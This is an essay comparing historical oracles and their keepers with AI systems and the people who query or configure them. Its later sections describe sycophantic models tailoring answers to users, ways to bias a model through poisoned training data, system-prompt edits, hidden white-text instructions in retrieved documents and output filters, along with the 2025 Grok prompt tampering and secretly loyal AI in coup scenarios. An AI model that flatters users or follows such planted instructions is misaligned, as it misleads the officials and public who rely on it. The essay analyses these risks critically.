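The Aro are a community of traders from Arochukwu, in what is now south-eastern Nigeria. Their oracle, Ibini Ukpabi, spoke from a cave in a sacred forest, and the British called it the "Long Juju". Western Kentucky University's *Inside the Cave Temple Complex of Chukwu Abiama and Ibin Ukpabi* describes it as the highest court in Igboland, the Igbo homeland. Between the 17th and 19th centuries the Aro set up branch shrines in many Igbo towns, often near their own trading posts and slaveholding quarters. They took a leading part in settling local disputes and decided which cases went to the main oracle. The oracle condemned some of the guilty to death and others to slavery. Tunnels led from the cave to the slave routes, and boats took the captives to the port of Calabar.

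This arrangement gave the Aro control over access and a financial interest in the verdict. A family in a distant town could not bypass the local Aro, because the Aro also decided on appeals. A conviction could supply the same network with someone to sell, and the profits could pay for more trading posts, which would bring in more disputes. The Aro could profit this way without altering any of the oracle's answers.

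Accounts disagree about how many captives came from the oracle. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Aro Confederacy*, the charge that the oracle's priests forced pilgrims into slavery comes from European reports, and British portrayals of the Aro as bloodthirsty cannibals differ sharply from how the Aro described themselves. British officials had reason to exaggerate, because they were justifying a military expedition against a commercial rival. Modern historians put more weight on trade and violence. In a chapter excerpted by the University of Stirling, John Oriji writes that most of the slaves the Aro obtained in northern Igboland came from raids, kidnapping and wars involving their allies, the Abam warriors. Raids were relatively rare near Arochukwu, since they would have disrupted trade and frightened away pilgrims. The Aro also didn't raid the coastal towns, because those towns had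 cannons.

In *The Slave Trade and Culture in the Bight of Biafra*, Nwokeji attributes the growth of the region's slave trade mainly to the rise of the Aro merchant network. No large centralised state stood behind the trade. On this reading, the oracle was one part of a business that also had warriors, credit, alliances and safe roads. It probably mattered most where the Aro could not or did not want to use force, because it gave strangers a reason to let them in.

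A British expedition set out to destroy the oracle in 1901–2 and announced that it had succeeded. According to the Western Kentucky University account, the shrine survived and the Aro kept it secret, but people believed the British and stopped bringing cases. If so, the Aro lost much of their influence even though the shrine was intact. It is unclear how much of that loss came from the change in belief, because the British had also defeated the Aro and taken control of the region.

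### Amun's government at Thebes

During Egypt's 21st Dynasty, from about 1070 to 945 BC, kings ruled the north from Tanis, while the high priests of the god Amun governed the south from Thebes and presented many of their decisions as Amun's. Priests carried the god's statue through the temple in a boat-shaped shrine, and someone, often the high priest, put a question to it. The shrine moved forward if the god agreed and back if he refused.

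An inscription at Karnak describes the case of Thutmose, a temple official suspected of misconduct. The high priest Pinudjem II laid two documents before the god Amun, one stating that there were matters to investigate and the other that there were none. Amun chose the second, and chose it again when the priest repeated the test. Another high priest, Menkheperre, asked Amun to let a group of exiles come home from the western oases and to forbid such banishments in future, and Amun agreed. An amnesty can make a ruler look weak to his supporters, but Menkheperre could attribute this one to the god. Nobody knows whether the men carrying Amun's shrine steered it on purpose. Under a heavy load, they could also have moved towards the answer they expected without intending to.

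The high priests had military command, wealth and royal relatives as well as an oracle. Herihor and Piankh, who founded the arrangement, were army commanders as well as priests, and their successors kept the military titles. Amun's temples were also rich. A papyrus from about 1150 BC assigns his Theban estate more than 86,000 people and roughly 2,400 square kilometres of land. The family was also related to the kings at Tanis. Oracles probably made its rule easier to accept, but it could also use soldiers against opponents who doubted them.

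The arrangement ended when Shoshenq I, the founder of the next dynasty, made his own son high priest. He did not need to discredit Amun, because whoever held that office controlled access to the god. A king strong enough to choose the high priest could therefore control what was said in the god's name.

Delphi's keepers, by comparison, had prestige and fees but no substantial army, and they never ruled Greece. In 356 BC their neighbours the Phocians seized the sanctuary and later spent its treasure on mercenaries. The four cases suggest that an oracle helps people who already have force or wealth to govern more easily, and that keepers without either remain vulnerable to anyone who has them. But four cases can't prove a rule, and historians know about these four because they were prominent.

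### From carrying documents to setting policy

Some intermediaries start without power and gain it from the work itself. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) describes how this happened at the Chinese imperial court, where the emperor had the right to decide everything but could not read everything. Niu separates *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern. This is close to the distinction between formal and real authority. The "trap" is that *potestas* can pass to whoever filters the documents and drafts the replies, while the emperor keeps *auctoritas*.

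Niu's first case comes from the Qin dynasty. In 207 BC the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was. Some stayed silent, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who called it a deer prosecuted. Nobody had been fooled about the animal, but Zhao Gao had learned who would defy him and had shown everyone else that they could be prosecuted for honesty. From then on the emperor could not check the chancellor's word by asking his officials.

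Under the Tang dynasty the change was more gradual. After the An Lushan rebellion of 755–763, emperors wanted to get orders to their generals faster than the civil service could carry them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. These men, the Commissioners for Privy Affairs, came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Niu gives the example of an accurate famine report that the emperor reads only after he has approved a military campaign, so it plays no part in his decision. An overloaded ruler deals with whatever is on top of the pile, so the person who arranges the pile chooses which problems the state treats as urgent. Officials who want something done then have reason to court that person as well as the emperor.

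The Ming founder tried to prevent this by abolishing the post of chief minister in 1380. That left him and his successors with more paperwork than one person could handle, and a body of secretaries grew up to help. They read each incoming document and attached a slip with a proposed reply. The emperor could approve the slip in red ink or write his own answer. He usually approved the draft, because rejecting it meant working through the problem from the beginning. This is Niu's best evidence for entrenchment, because an emperor with absolute power abolished the office and the need for it produced a replacement.

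The three cases look different when force is considered. Zhao Gao drove the emperor to his death and was himself killed soon afterwards. The Tang eunuchs lasted much longer, but from the late eighth century they also commanded the main palace army and could install and depose emperors. A warlord had them massacred in 903. The Ming secretaries had no troops, and emperors could dismiss any of them at will, although their handling of documents made the post itself hard to abolish.

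Niu finds a modern counterpart for each case. Software that searches a ministry's files and shows an official the ten most relevant does the work of the Tang commissioners. A language model that drafts the reply does the work of the Ming secretaries. For the Qin case, Niu points to models that learned to agree with their users because people rated agreeable answers highly. This parallel is the weakest, because Qin officials lied to please a chancellor who gained from it, whereas a flattering chatbot misleads its user without necessarily benefiting anyone else. The other two parallels are closer, but they leave open who gains. An official who can change the search settings or the drafting instructions is in the commissioners' position. If nobody pays attention to those settings and instructions, the minister may lose control without anyone else gaining it.

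### Fewer recorded failures

An intermediary who filters what reaches the top can also filter out news of his own mistakes. Niu looks for signs of this in ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. He checks whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn largely from press reports, lists at least one incident for each country in each year. Niu then compares this with the country's score a year earlier on a United Nations index of online public services, adjusting for fixed differences between countries and a general trend over time.

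Countries became less likely to have a recorded incident as their online services improved. A rise of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 index was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the probability of any incident. This estimate is based on 80 observations and is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A second method gives a result that is significant at that level, but it can use only the six countries that had incidents in some years and not in others. Online services had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per head.

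Even if the pattern is real, either competence or concealment could explain it. Suppose a country's AI systems fail 100 times a year and the press finds out about one failure in ten, which puts ten in the database. That count will fall to five if the government halves the number of failures, but also if the number of failures stays the same and the government halves the chance that the press hears of them. Niu calls this observational equivalence and accepts that the data cannot show which explanation is right.

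Niu leans towards concealment because of two cases in countries with highly digital governments: Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised false debts against welfare recipients, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair. In both, harm built up for years before it became a national scandal. But a government that quietly fixed its errors would leave no scandal to study, so such cases cannot show which explanation is more common. The database also fits the theory poorly because it includes failures by private companies, such as car makers and social networks, which a ministry with good online services would have little power to hide.

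Telling the two explanations apart would require a count of failures that does not depend on the agency or the press. An outside body could redo a random sample of decisions. The lack of reported failures would reflect competence if the body found few errors, but would mean complaints were getting lost if it found many.

### Unequal access to frontier models

AI companies now decide who may use some of the most capable systems. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. It cited a leap in the model's ability to hack software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June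 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

The restriction was reasonable, since a tool that can break into software is dangerous in the wrong hands. But it let one company, Anthropic, decide who got a head start, and most people had no way to test its description of the danger. The general release reduced the inequality without ending it, because users could now use a model of that class, though not for every kind of request.

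Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that unequal access to AI could let a small group take over a state. People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse to fire, just as civil servants can refuse to process orders. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their consent. One route to a takeover is exclusive access. The head of a company or a government might control systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use them before others caught up. The other two routes involve AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, or that someone has secretly made loyal.

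Unlike an oracle's power, this power doesn't depend on trust. A group that uses a private model to break into a bank's computers doesn't need anybody to trust the model. But the two kinds of power can reinforce each other. The histories of Rome and Thebes suggest that an oracle is most useful to people who already have force, and a group that had gained force through AI could then present its decisions as the verdict of a superior intelligence.

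Whether control of access turns into lasting power depends largely on how large the lead is and whether anyone else can respond. Rival companies have similar systems, governments can inspect or seize a company's computers, and a leader still needs staff who might talk. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would answer that these checks weaken as AI takes over more of the work. Their scenario is a forecast, and the Mythos release is only weak evidence for it because the early users were organisations with systems to defend.

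*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) objects to treating AI only as a tool. It proposes that the law regard certain advanced systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses. It argues that systems which screen job applicants or approve loans have effects that no single human chose or can fully predict, though it does not claim that these systems are conscious. This describes some harms fairly, but it can obscure who has gained power by drawing attention to the system and away from the people who own it. Egyptians who accepted that Amun had granted an amnesty likewise treated the god as the actor, which suited the high priest.

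The main check on a monopoly is the spread of open-weight models, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so their own staff may be further ahead than these figures suggest.

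In the gatekeeper model, an open-weight model is the rival that is right 85 per cent of the time. Because people can ask the rival instead, anyone who wants to misreport answers to general questions for years has little scope to do so. The rival offers less protection against someone who needs only a brief lead. Three months is long enough to steal data or win an election, and the effects may last after everyone else has caught up.

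An open-weight model also can't replace an answer that has official force. If a ministry stops a claimant's benefit, she can download a capable model, but she can't repeat the ministry's assessment without its data and instructions. Even if she gets a different result, the ministry doesn't have to accept it. Romans could find other prophecies before Augustus burned them, but the verse that led the Senate to drop its plan to send an army with Ptolemy came from the official Books.

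## Choosing the question and selecting the answer

A gatekeeper who reverses an oracle's answers risks exposure whenever somebody else asks the same question. He runs less risk if he reports only answers the oracle gave, and gets the ones he wants by choosing what to ask and which replies to pass on. People who rely on him will then be misled even if the oracle is accurate and nobody has tampered with it.

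### Asking until the answer is yes

Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. A minister wants to know whether a firm can finish a road on time, and thinks the chances are even. Her adviser asks the system once and reports that it answered yes. She should now be 80 per cent confident that the firm can finish on time, because the system is four times as likely to answer yes about a firm that can as about one that can't.

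Now suppose the adviser wants the firm to win. He asks five times and reports a "yes" if he gets at least one. If the system's errors are independent, his chance of getting one is 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97 per cent for a firm that can finish, and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67.2 per cent for a firm that can't. The minister's confidence should therefore be

0.9997 / (0.9997 + 0.672) = 0.598

or about 60 per cent. If she doesn't know about the other four attempts, she will still believe 80 per cent. The more often he asks, the less his "yes" is worth:

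| Times the adviser asks | Chance of at least one "yes" about a firm that can't finish | Confidence that a reported "yes" justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |

Asking repeatedly is good practice if the adviser reports every answer. The majority of five independent answers would be right 94 per cent of the time. If he got one "yes" and four "no"s and told the minister so, her confidence that "yes" is correct should fall to about 1.5 per cent. Seeing the answers he would otherwise have discarded can therefore reverse her decision.

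Economists have studied this problem as selective disclosure. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, models a sender who can prove that each result is genuine but cannot prove that he has shown all of them. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) defines the "naive belief" as what the audience would conclude if it assumed nothing was missing. In the example, the naive belief is 80 per cent.

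A more suspicious minister would allow for hidden attempts, but she would have to guess how many there were. If she thinks half of all advisers ask once and half ask five times, a reported "yes" should leave her about 67 per cent confident. She will then give too little weight to an honest adviser who asked only once, and he has no easy way to prove it.

Repeated answers from one language model are rarely independent, because they come from the same training and the same prompt. A model that has learned something false will tend to repeat it. If all five answers are always identical, the adviser gains nothing by asking again, and a reported "yes" is still correct 80 per cent of the time. If the answers are identical on half of all questions and independent on the rest, a reported "yes" is correct about 67 per cent of the time.

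Correlation therefore limits what an adviser can gain by discarding answers, but it also lets him mislead people by truthfully saying that he asked five times and got "yes" each time. Five "yes" answers would justify 99.9 per cent confidence if the errors were independent, but they justify no more than one does if the model always repeats its first answer. An adviser who keeps getting the same unwelcome answer can also reword the question or switch to a different model.

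### Designing the test

An intermediary can also gain from his choice of question when he hides nothing. The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both kinds of mistake. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, so without further evidence the judge acquits everyone.

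The prosecutor may choose any investigation, but he has to report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works. Everyone also knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, so a perfect investigation would get him convictions in 30 per cent of cases. He does better with one that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 guilty ones and, on average, 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Someone it implicates is then 50 per cent likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict (if she needed slightly more, he could make the test slightly stricter). The prosecutor therefore wins 60 per cent of his cases.

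The judge reasons correctly but gains nothing from the evidence. Only the prosecutor, who designed the investigation, benefits from it. If the judge acquitted all 100 defendants, she would be right about 70 of them. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, so she is again right about 70.

Hidden repetition works because the minister is wrong about what her adviser did, so she can correct her belief once she sees all the answers. The judge already knows everything about the prosecutor's test and would have to order a different one to protect herself. So a ministry may still be steering the result even if it publishes its question and every answer. For example, if it asks an AI system whether there is "any risk" that a firm will finish late, the system may flag every bad firm along with many good ones.

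The prosecutor in this example has unusual advantages, since he can set the error rates exactly and the judge trusts his description of them. But *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds that a sender who picks which results to disclose can sometimes do just as well, because the audience allows for his selection when interpreting what he shows. This works only if silence brings the response he likes least, as when the judge acquits if the prosecutor shows her nothing. An audience that sensibly treats silence as a bad sign can still be persuaded this way.

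### How wording moves a language model's answer

An official may be able to push a chatbot's answers in a chosen direction. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch tested this in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, using the kind of prompts it expected officials to write. One prompt came from a fictional policy analyst who needed replies to two emails about regulating AI. The first was from the office of Saskia Esken, of Germany's centre-left SPD, and the second was from the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU. Both emails asked what the evidence "most strongly supports" and said the office wanted to acknowledge uncertainties. The model told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and told Merz's office that it favoured caution about regulation, each time with "medium" confidence.

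The example can't show whether the model responded to the politician's party or to the opinion in the email. AlgorithmWatch attributes the difference to the change of politician, but the emails also stated opposite worries, one about powerful incumbents and the other about the cost of compliance, and the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. An intermediary can take advantage of either effect by putting both the party and the opinion in his prompt and showing his minister only the reply. Researchers call the tendency to adjust an answer to the user's preferences sycophancy.

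In another test, a model rated, from 0 to 1, an argument that Switzerland should reconsider nuclear power. The argument scored 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's explanation was that such a view was implausible coming from the foundation. Many people would instead give an argument more weight if it had persuaded a natural opponent. Even an honest official could easily miss this effect, because it can occur without anything in the answer being false.

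These small-scale tests show that wording can reverse a model's conclusion, but AlgorithmWatch gives no figure for how often this happened. In some cases similar changes made no difference, and in others the output included a note that the user was asking for support for a particular position. Some official guidance nevertheless encourages civil servants to add context such as the name of the minister they are briefing. The order of the material in a prompt may also matter, so a careful official who asks a model to compare two bids would swap them and ask again, in case it favours whichever comes first.

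Courts face the same difficulty when judges ask chatbots what a word ordinarily means. According to Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, US appeals judge Kevin Newsom began using AI in 2024 for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes, and in 2025 a District of Columbia court used ChatGPT to help interpret what counts as common knowledge. Judges may not have to disclose that they consulted AI, according to the essay.

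In one 2024 case, the court had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom asked three chatbots the same question about the phrase ten times each, and disclosed how the replies varied. This was more honest than the adviser's handling of the five attempts, because readers can see the spread of answers and repeat the exercise.

The judge still chooses the question, and "What does 'physically restrained' ordinarily mean?" may lead to a different conclusion from "Can a gun physically restrain someone?" The chatbot's reliability is also hard to judge, because nothing that happens later will show what a phrase ordinarily means, whereas the minister can eventually find out whether the road was finished on time. A survey of ordinary speakers would be the closest thing to a check, but its results would also depend on the wording.

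### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The best-documented case of a government choosing its question concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created that year, cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and grant holders sued. The fullest account is federal judge Colleen McMahon's (2026) ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

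Trump had ordered agencies to end support for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated existing grants by how closely they related to DEI and a few other targeted subjects. Justin Fox of DOGE then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted the short description of each project into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No". A list of court exhibits from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, shows that Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions this way.

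The words "at all" set a very low bar, since almost any project about people or culture has some connection to diversity. Fox also did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. The 120-character limit left little room to explain that a connection was weak. Like the prosecutor's investigation, this test would catch nearly everything its designer was looking for and a great deal else.

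Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged a history museum's request for $349,000 to replace its heating and air-conditioning system, because it classed better preservation of the collections as DEI. McMahon lists other flagged projects, including the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and a scholarly edition of the laws of ancient Rome.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but the low bar alone could explain the answers. To test this, someone could tell ChatGPT that the user hopes to save the grants, then resubmit the 1,162 descriptions with the same question. If it flagged far fewer, the user's wishes would be influencing its answers.

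DOGE's simpler searches show that a source can be accurate and still give a slanted result. Fox also searched the grant descriptions for keywords such as "gay", "tribal" and "immigrants". A keyword search finds exactly the words it is given, but there were no corresponding searches for "white" or "heterosexual", according to the advocacy group Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

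DOGE cancelled some grants even though ChatGPT had answered that they did not involve DEI. Michael McDonald, the acting head of the NEH, wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the "DEI Rationale" beside it showed no DEI component. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh rejected this. By McMahon's count, DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants because it had labelled them as DEI, and more than 340 others without that label. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. DOGE accepted answers that supported cancellation and disregarded those that did not, so it fails the test of whether a user would follow an answer against their own interest.

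This also makes it hard to say how much difference ChatGPT made. If DOGE meant to cancel nearly everything, ChatGPT mainly supplied reasons for decisions DOGE would have made anyway. DOGE also did not use the prestige of AI to win obedience at the time. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and the letters to grant holders cited the president's agenda without mentioning AI. The case is strong evidence that an official can get a convenient answer by choosing the question, but it gives little reason to think that people deferred to the answer because a machine had produced it.

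The government later used ChatGPT's supposed independence in court, suggesting that any discrimination between viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". On 7 May 2026 she ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She barred the government from enforcing them but did not order immediate payment. The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the Constitutional Accountability Center says the appeals court is still considering the case.

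The public knows the prompt only because of the lawsuit. The government first presented the court with 27 documents as the complete record, and none mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered a proper search.

### The tariff formula

No comparable record exists for the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers soon worked out how it had calculated most of the rates. It divided the US trade deficit in goods with a country by US imports from that country, then halved the result, with a minimum tariff of 10 per cent. If the United States imported goods worth $100 million from a country and exported $40 million to it, the deficit would be $60 million and the tariff 30 per cent. The method produced high rates for some very poor countries that buy few American goods.

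People then found that several chatbots offered the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. Some inferred from this that officials had got the formula from a chatbot. AlgorithmWatch repeats the suggestion but calls it "admittedly unprovable".

The resemblance is weak evidence, because dividing a deficit by imports is a simple idea that an official could easily have had without help. Chatbots may also have suggested it because people had already written about something similar. Judging the match would require knowing how many prompts people tried before one produced the formula. Critics who tried many prompts and published only the matches would be making the same mistake as the adviser.

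If officials did use a chatbot, they also chose which parts of its answer to use. According to AlgorithmWatch, the chatbots' answers included warnings that the formula was extremely simplistic and carried many risks. But the administration did not present the tariffs as the work of an AI system, so even proof that a chatbot wrote the formula would not show that anyone used AI's authority to win acceptance for it.

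### Private and public interpretation

An answer can also mislead because of who gets to interpret it. Herodotus's stories of Croesus and the "wooden wall" contrast a powerful man interpreting an oracle's reply alone with a city debating one. Even if the details are invented, the stories show what Greeks thought could go wrong.

Before asking about a war with Persia, Croesus tested several oracles. He sent messengers to ask them, on the hundredth day after leaving, what he was doing at that moment. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze pot, which he thought nobody could guess. Delphi got it right, so he trusted its later reply that if he attacked Persia he would destroy a great empire, and he assumed the empire was Persia's. After his defeat he complained to Delphi, which replied that he should have sent again to ask which empire the god meant.

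Croesus's test showed that the oracle was accurate, but it could not show that he would understand the next answer. He strongly wanted to hear one thing, and nobody around him had both the standing and the motive to suggest that the answer could be read another way. An official who privately asks a chatbot about a plan he already favours is in much the same position.

The Athenians consulted Delphi as the Persians prepared to invade. The priestess first told their envoys that the Athenians should flee to the ends of the earth. A prominent Delphian advised the dismayed envoys to go back with olive branches and ask again. This time the priestess said that only a "wooden wall" would not fall, and that "divine Salamis" would destroy women's children. The envoys wrote down this second answer and put it before the assembly.

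Some older citizens thought the wooden wall was a fence that had once surrounded the Acropolis. Others thought it meant the fleet, but the professional interpreters took the line about Salamis to foretell a defeat at sea and advised the Athenians to leave the country. The politician Themistocles argued that the god would have called the island "cruel" rather than "divine" if Athenians were going to die there. The assembly agreed with him, and the fleet won at Salamis. His argument was not rigorous, but he had to make it in front of people who knew the oracle's words and could interpret them differently.

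The Athenians debated openly, but they were debating the second of two answers. Herodotus says that the envoys wrote down this milder reply and presented it to the people. He does not say whether they also read out the first. If they did not, the assembly could argue about what the wooden wall meant but had no reason to ask why the god had changed his advice.

Ministers' use of chatbots is usually closer to Croesus's private consultation. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts, usually going through four or five rounds. When AlgorithmWatch requested the prompts he had written in his official capacity, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that role. Refining an idea this way is not improper, but colleagues who see only the final version can't tell which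 alternatives he rejected. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained seven prompts that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had put to ChatGPT, including a request for podcasts he might appear on. The government has since rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

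## Altering the source: bribed priests and reconfigured models

An adviser who picks among honest answers needs the oracle to give at least one he likes, but someone who can change the oracle itself does not. The best-attested ancient case comes from Sparta. In about 491 BC one of its two kings, Cleomenes, wanted to get rid of the other, Demaratus, who had obstructed his campaigns. He had a pretext in an old story that, when Demaratus was born, King Ariston had counted the months since his wedding on his fingers and sworn that the boy could not be his.

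Cleomenes made a deal with Leotychidas, a relative of Demaratus who stood to gain his throne, and Leotychidas swore that Demaratus was not Ariston's son. According to Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation), the Spartans disagreed over this, and at Cleomenes's prompting they sent envoys to ask the oracle at Delphi. Cleomenes had won over Cobon, an influential man there, who persuaded the priestess, Periallus, to say what Cleomenes wanted. She told the envoys that Demaratus was not Ariston's son, and Leotychidas became king.

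The envoys asked a clear question, so anyone who watched only them would have seen nothing wrong. The reply was unambiguous, unlike the one Croesus received about his war, and nobody could prove who had fathered a man born decades earlier. When the scheme came to light, Cobon went into exile and Periallus lost her post. Cleomenes fled Sparta and died violently soon after his return. But Demaratus, who had by then gone over to the Persians, never got his throne back. By the time people learned that the answer was corrupt, Leotychidas no longer depended on it, and he remained king for more than a decade, until the Spartans tried him for taking a bribe.

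### How far to trust the stories

Herodotus mentions no payment to Cobon or Periallus, though writers often call this bribery. Cleomenes may not have needed to pay. Sparta's royal families had inherited friendships at Delphi over generations, as Pechatnova (2022) argues in *Религиозный фактор в политике спартанских царей*, and Delphi usually took the kings' side in disputes.

Herodotus says that the Alcmaeonids, an exiled Athenian family, wanted Sparta to drive out the tyrants ruling Athens, so they paid the priestess at Delphi to tell every Spartan who consulted her, on private or public business, to free Athens. The Spartans were friends of the tyrants, but in 510 BC their king Cleomenes led the army that removed them. Pechatnova notes that some historians think Sparta itself had the most to gain from the tyrants' removal. If so, the oracle may only have given the Spartans a respectable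 reason to turn on their friends.

A third accusation concerns Pleistoanax, a Spartan king who went into exile in 446 BC under suspicion of taking a bribe to withdraw from Athenian territory. His enemies claimed that he and his brother had bribed the priestess to tell Spartan envoys repeatedly to bring home "the seed of the demigod", meaning Pleistoanax, or face famine. The Spartans restored him in the twentieth year of his exile. Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1919 translation) reports the bribery of the priestess only as an accusation.

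Each of these stories served someone's interests. Demaratus's supporters wanted to show that he was the rightful king, and Pleistoanax's enemies wanted to show that he was not. Herodotus also had friends at Delphi to protect. He writes that a Delphian engraved a false inscription on a golden vessel from Croesus to make it look like a Spartan gift, and that he knows the man's name but will not reveal it. The Demaratus story is the most credible of the three, because Herodotus names the people involved and reports that two of them lost their positions. But he wrote it down decades later and does not explain how the scheme came to light. We cannot tell from such stories how common bribery was, because successful bribes may have left no trace and losers had reason to invent bribes that never happened.

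Forgers could also alter written prophecies. Onomacritus, who edited a collection of verses attributed to the legendary poet Musaeus, inserted one predicting that the islands off Lemnos would vanish into the sea. According to Herodotus, the poet Lasus caught him doing it, and Athens's ruling family banished him. A written collection is easier to protect than a priestess's spoken reply, such as the one about Demaratus, because a reader can compare the collection with an earlier copy.

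Delphi kept its standing, and about ten years after the Demaratus affair the Athenians asked it how to survive the Persian invasion. Greeks could blame Periallus and Cobon without doubting Apollo, and punishing the two may have reassured people that the oracle was sound again. Some clients still took precautions. Athens later sealed the possible answers in jars so that the priestess could not know which one she was choosing.

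### Five ways to alter an AI system

Just as a bribed priestess could change an oracle's answers, the people who build and run an AI system can change its answers in at least five ways. Developers first train a language model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the text in its training data well. Whoever selects that text can leave out reports critical of a building firm or add hundreds of flattering ones. Developers then train the model further by showing it examples of good answers or rewarding the answers they prefer. Someone could use this stage to make the model more favourable to one firm or political party.

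The other three ways don't change the model's weights. One is to edit the operator's standing instructions, often called the system prompt. An official could add the sentence "Treat firms less than ten years old as high risk" in a minute, without any technical skill, and it would affect every later ranking. Many systems also search a collection of files or the web and add what they find to the prompt, so anyone who controls those documents can influence the answer. A bidder might even use white text on a white page to hide an instruction in its bid to rank it first. Finally, a separate program may filter the output, for instance to block insults, and the same kind of program could delete every warning about a favoured firm.

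| What someone changes | Who can change it | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer's staff, or outsiders who publish pages the developer is likely to collect | Staff who inspect the data |
| Further training | The developer, or anyone who runs an open-weight model | Testers who still have the earlier version |
| Standing instructions | Any employee or contractor with permission to edit them | Colleagues who review edits, or users who get the model to reveal them |
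| Retrieved documents | Whoever runs the search, or the documents' authors | Anyone who can see what the search returned |
| Output filter | The operator's staff | Staff who can compare answers before and after filtering |

A change to a model's weights affects every product built on that version, whereas other changes, such as an added instruction, usually affect only one. These other changes are also cheaper and easier to reverse. An official could add an instruction on the morning of a tender and remove it that evening, and the only record would be in an edit log that his own office may control.

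### Changes to Grok in 2025

The best-documented alterations of a widely used chatbot concern Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and also replies publicly to users of his social network, X. In February 2025 users got Grok to display its standing instructions, which included one to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed that instruction, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the company, said an employee had added it without approval.

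On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews and have staff monitor the answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible.

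The Alcmaeonids had supposedly arranged something similar, with Spartans hearing the same political demand whatever they asked. The Spartans apparently took the repetition as a sign that the god was serious. Grok's users spotted the problem within hours because they could see one another's answers, and a reply about South Africa was clearly off topic under a post about baseball. A subtler instruction that changed only answers about South African politics might have lasted much longer.

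In early July xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised four days later. It blamed an update to code outside the language model, saying the update had been active for 16 hours and had made the bot echo users' extremist posts. If that explanation is right, people at xAI drastically but unintentionally altered Grok's behaviour without changing its weights.

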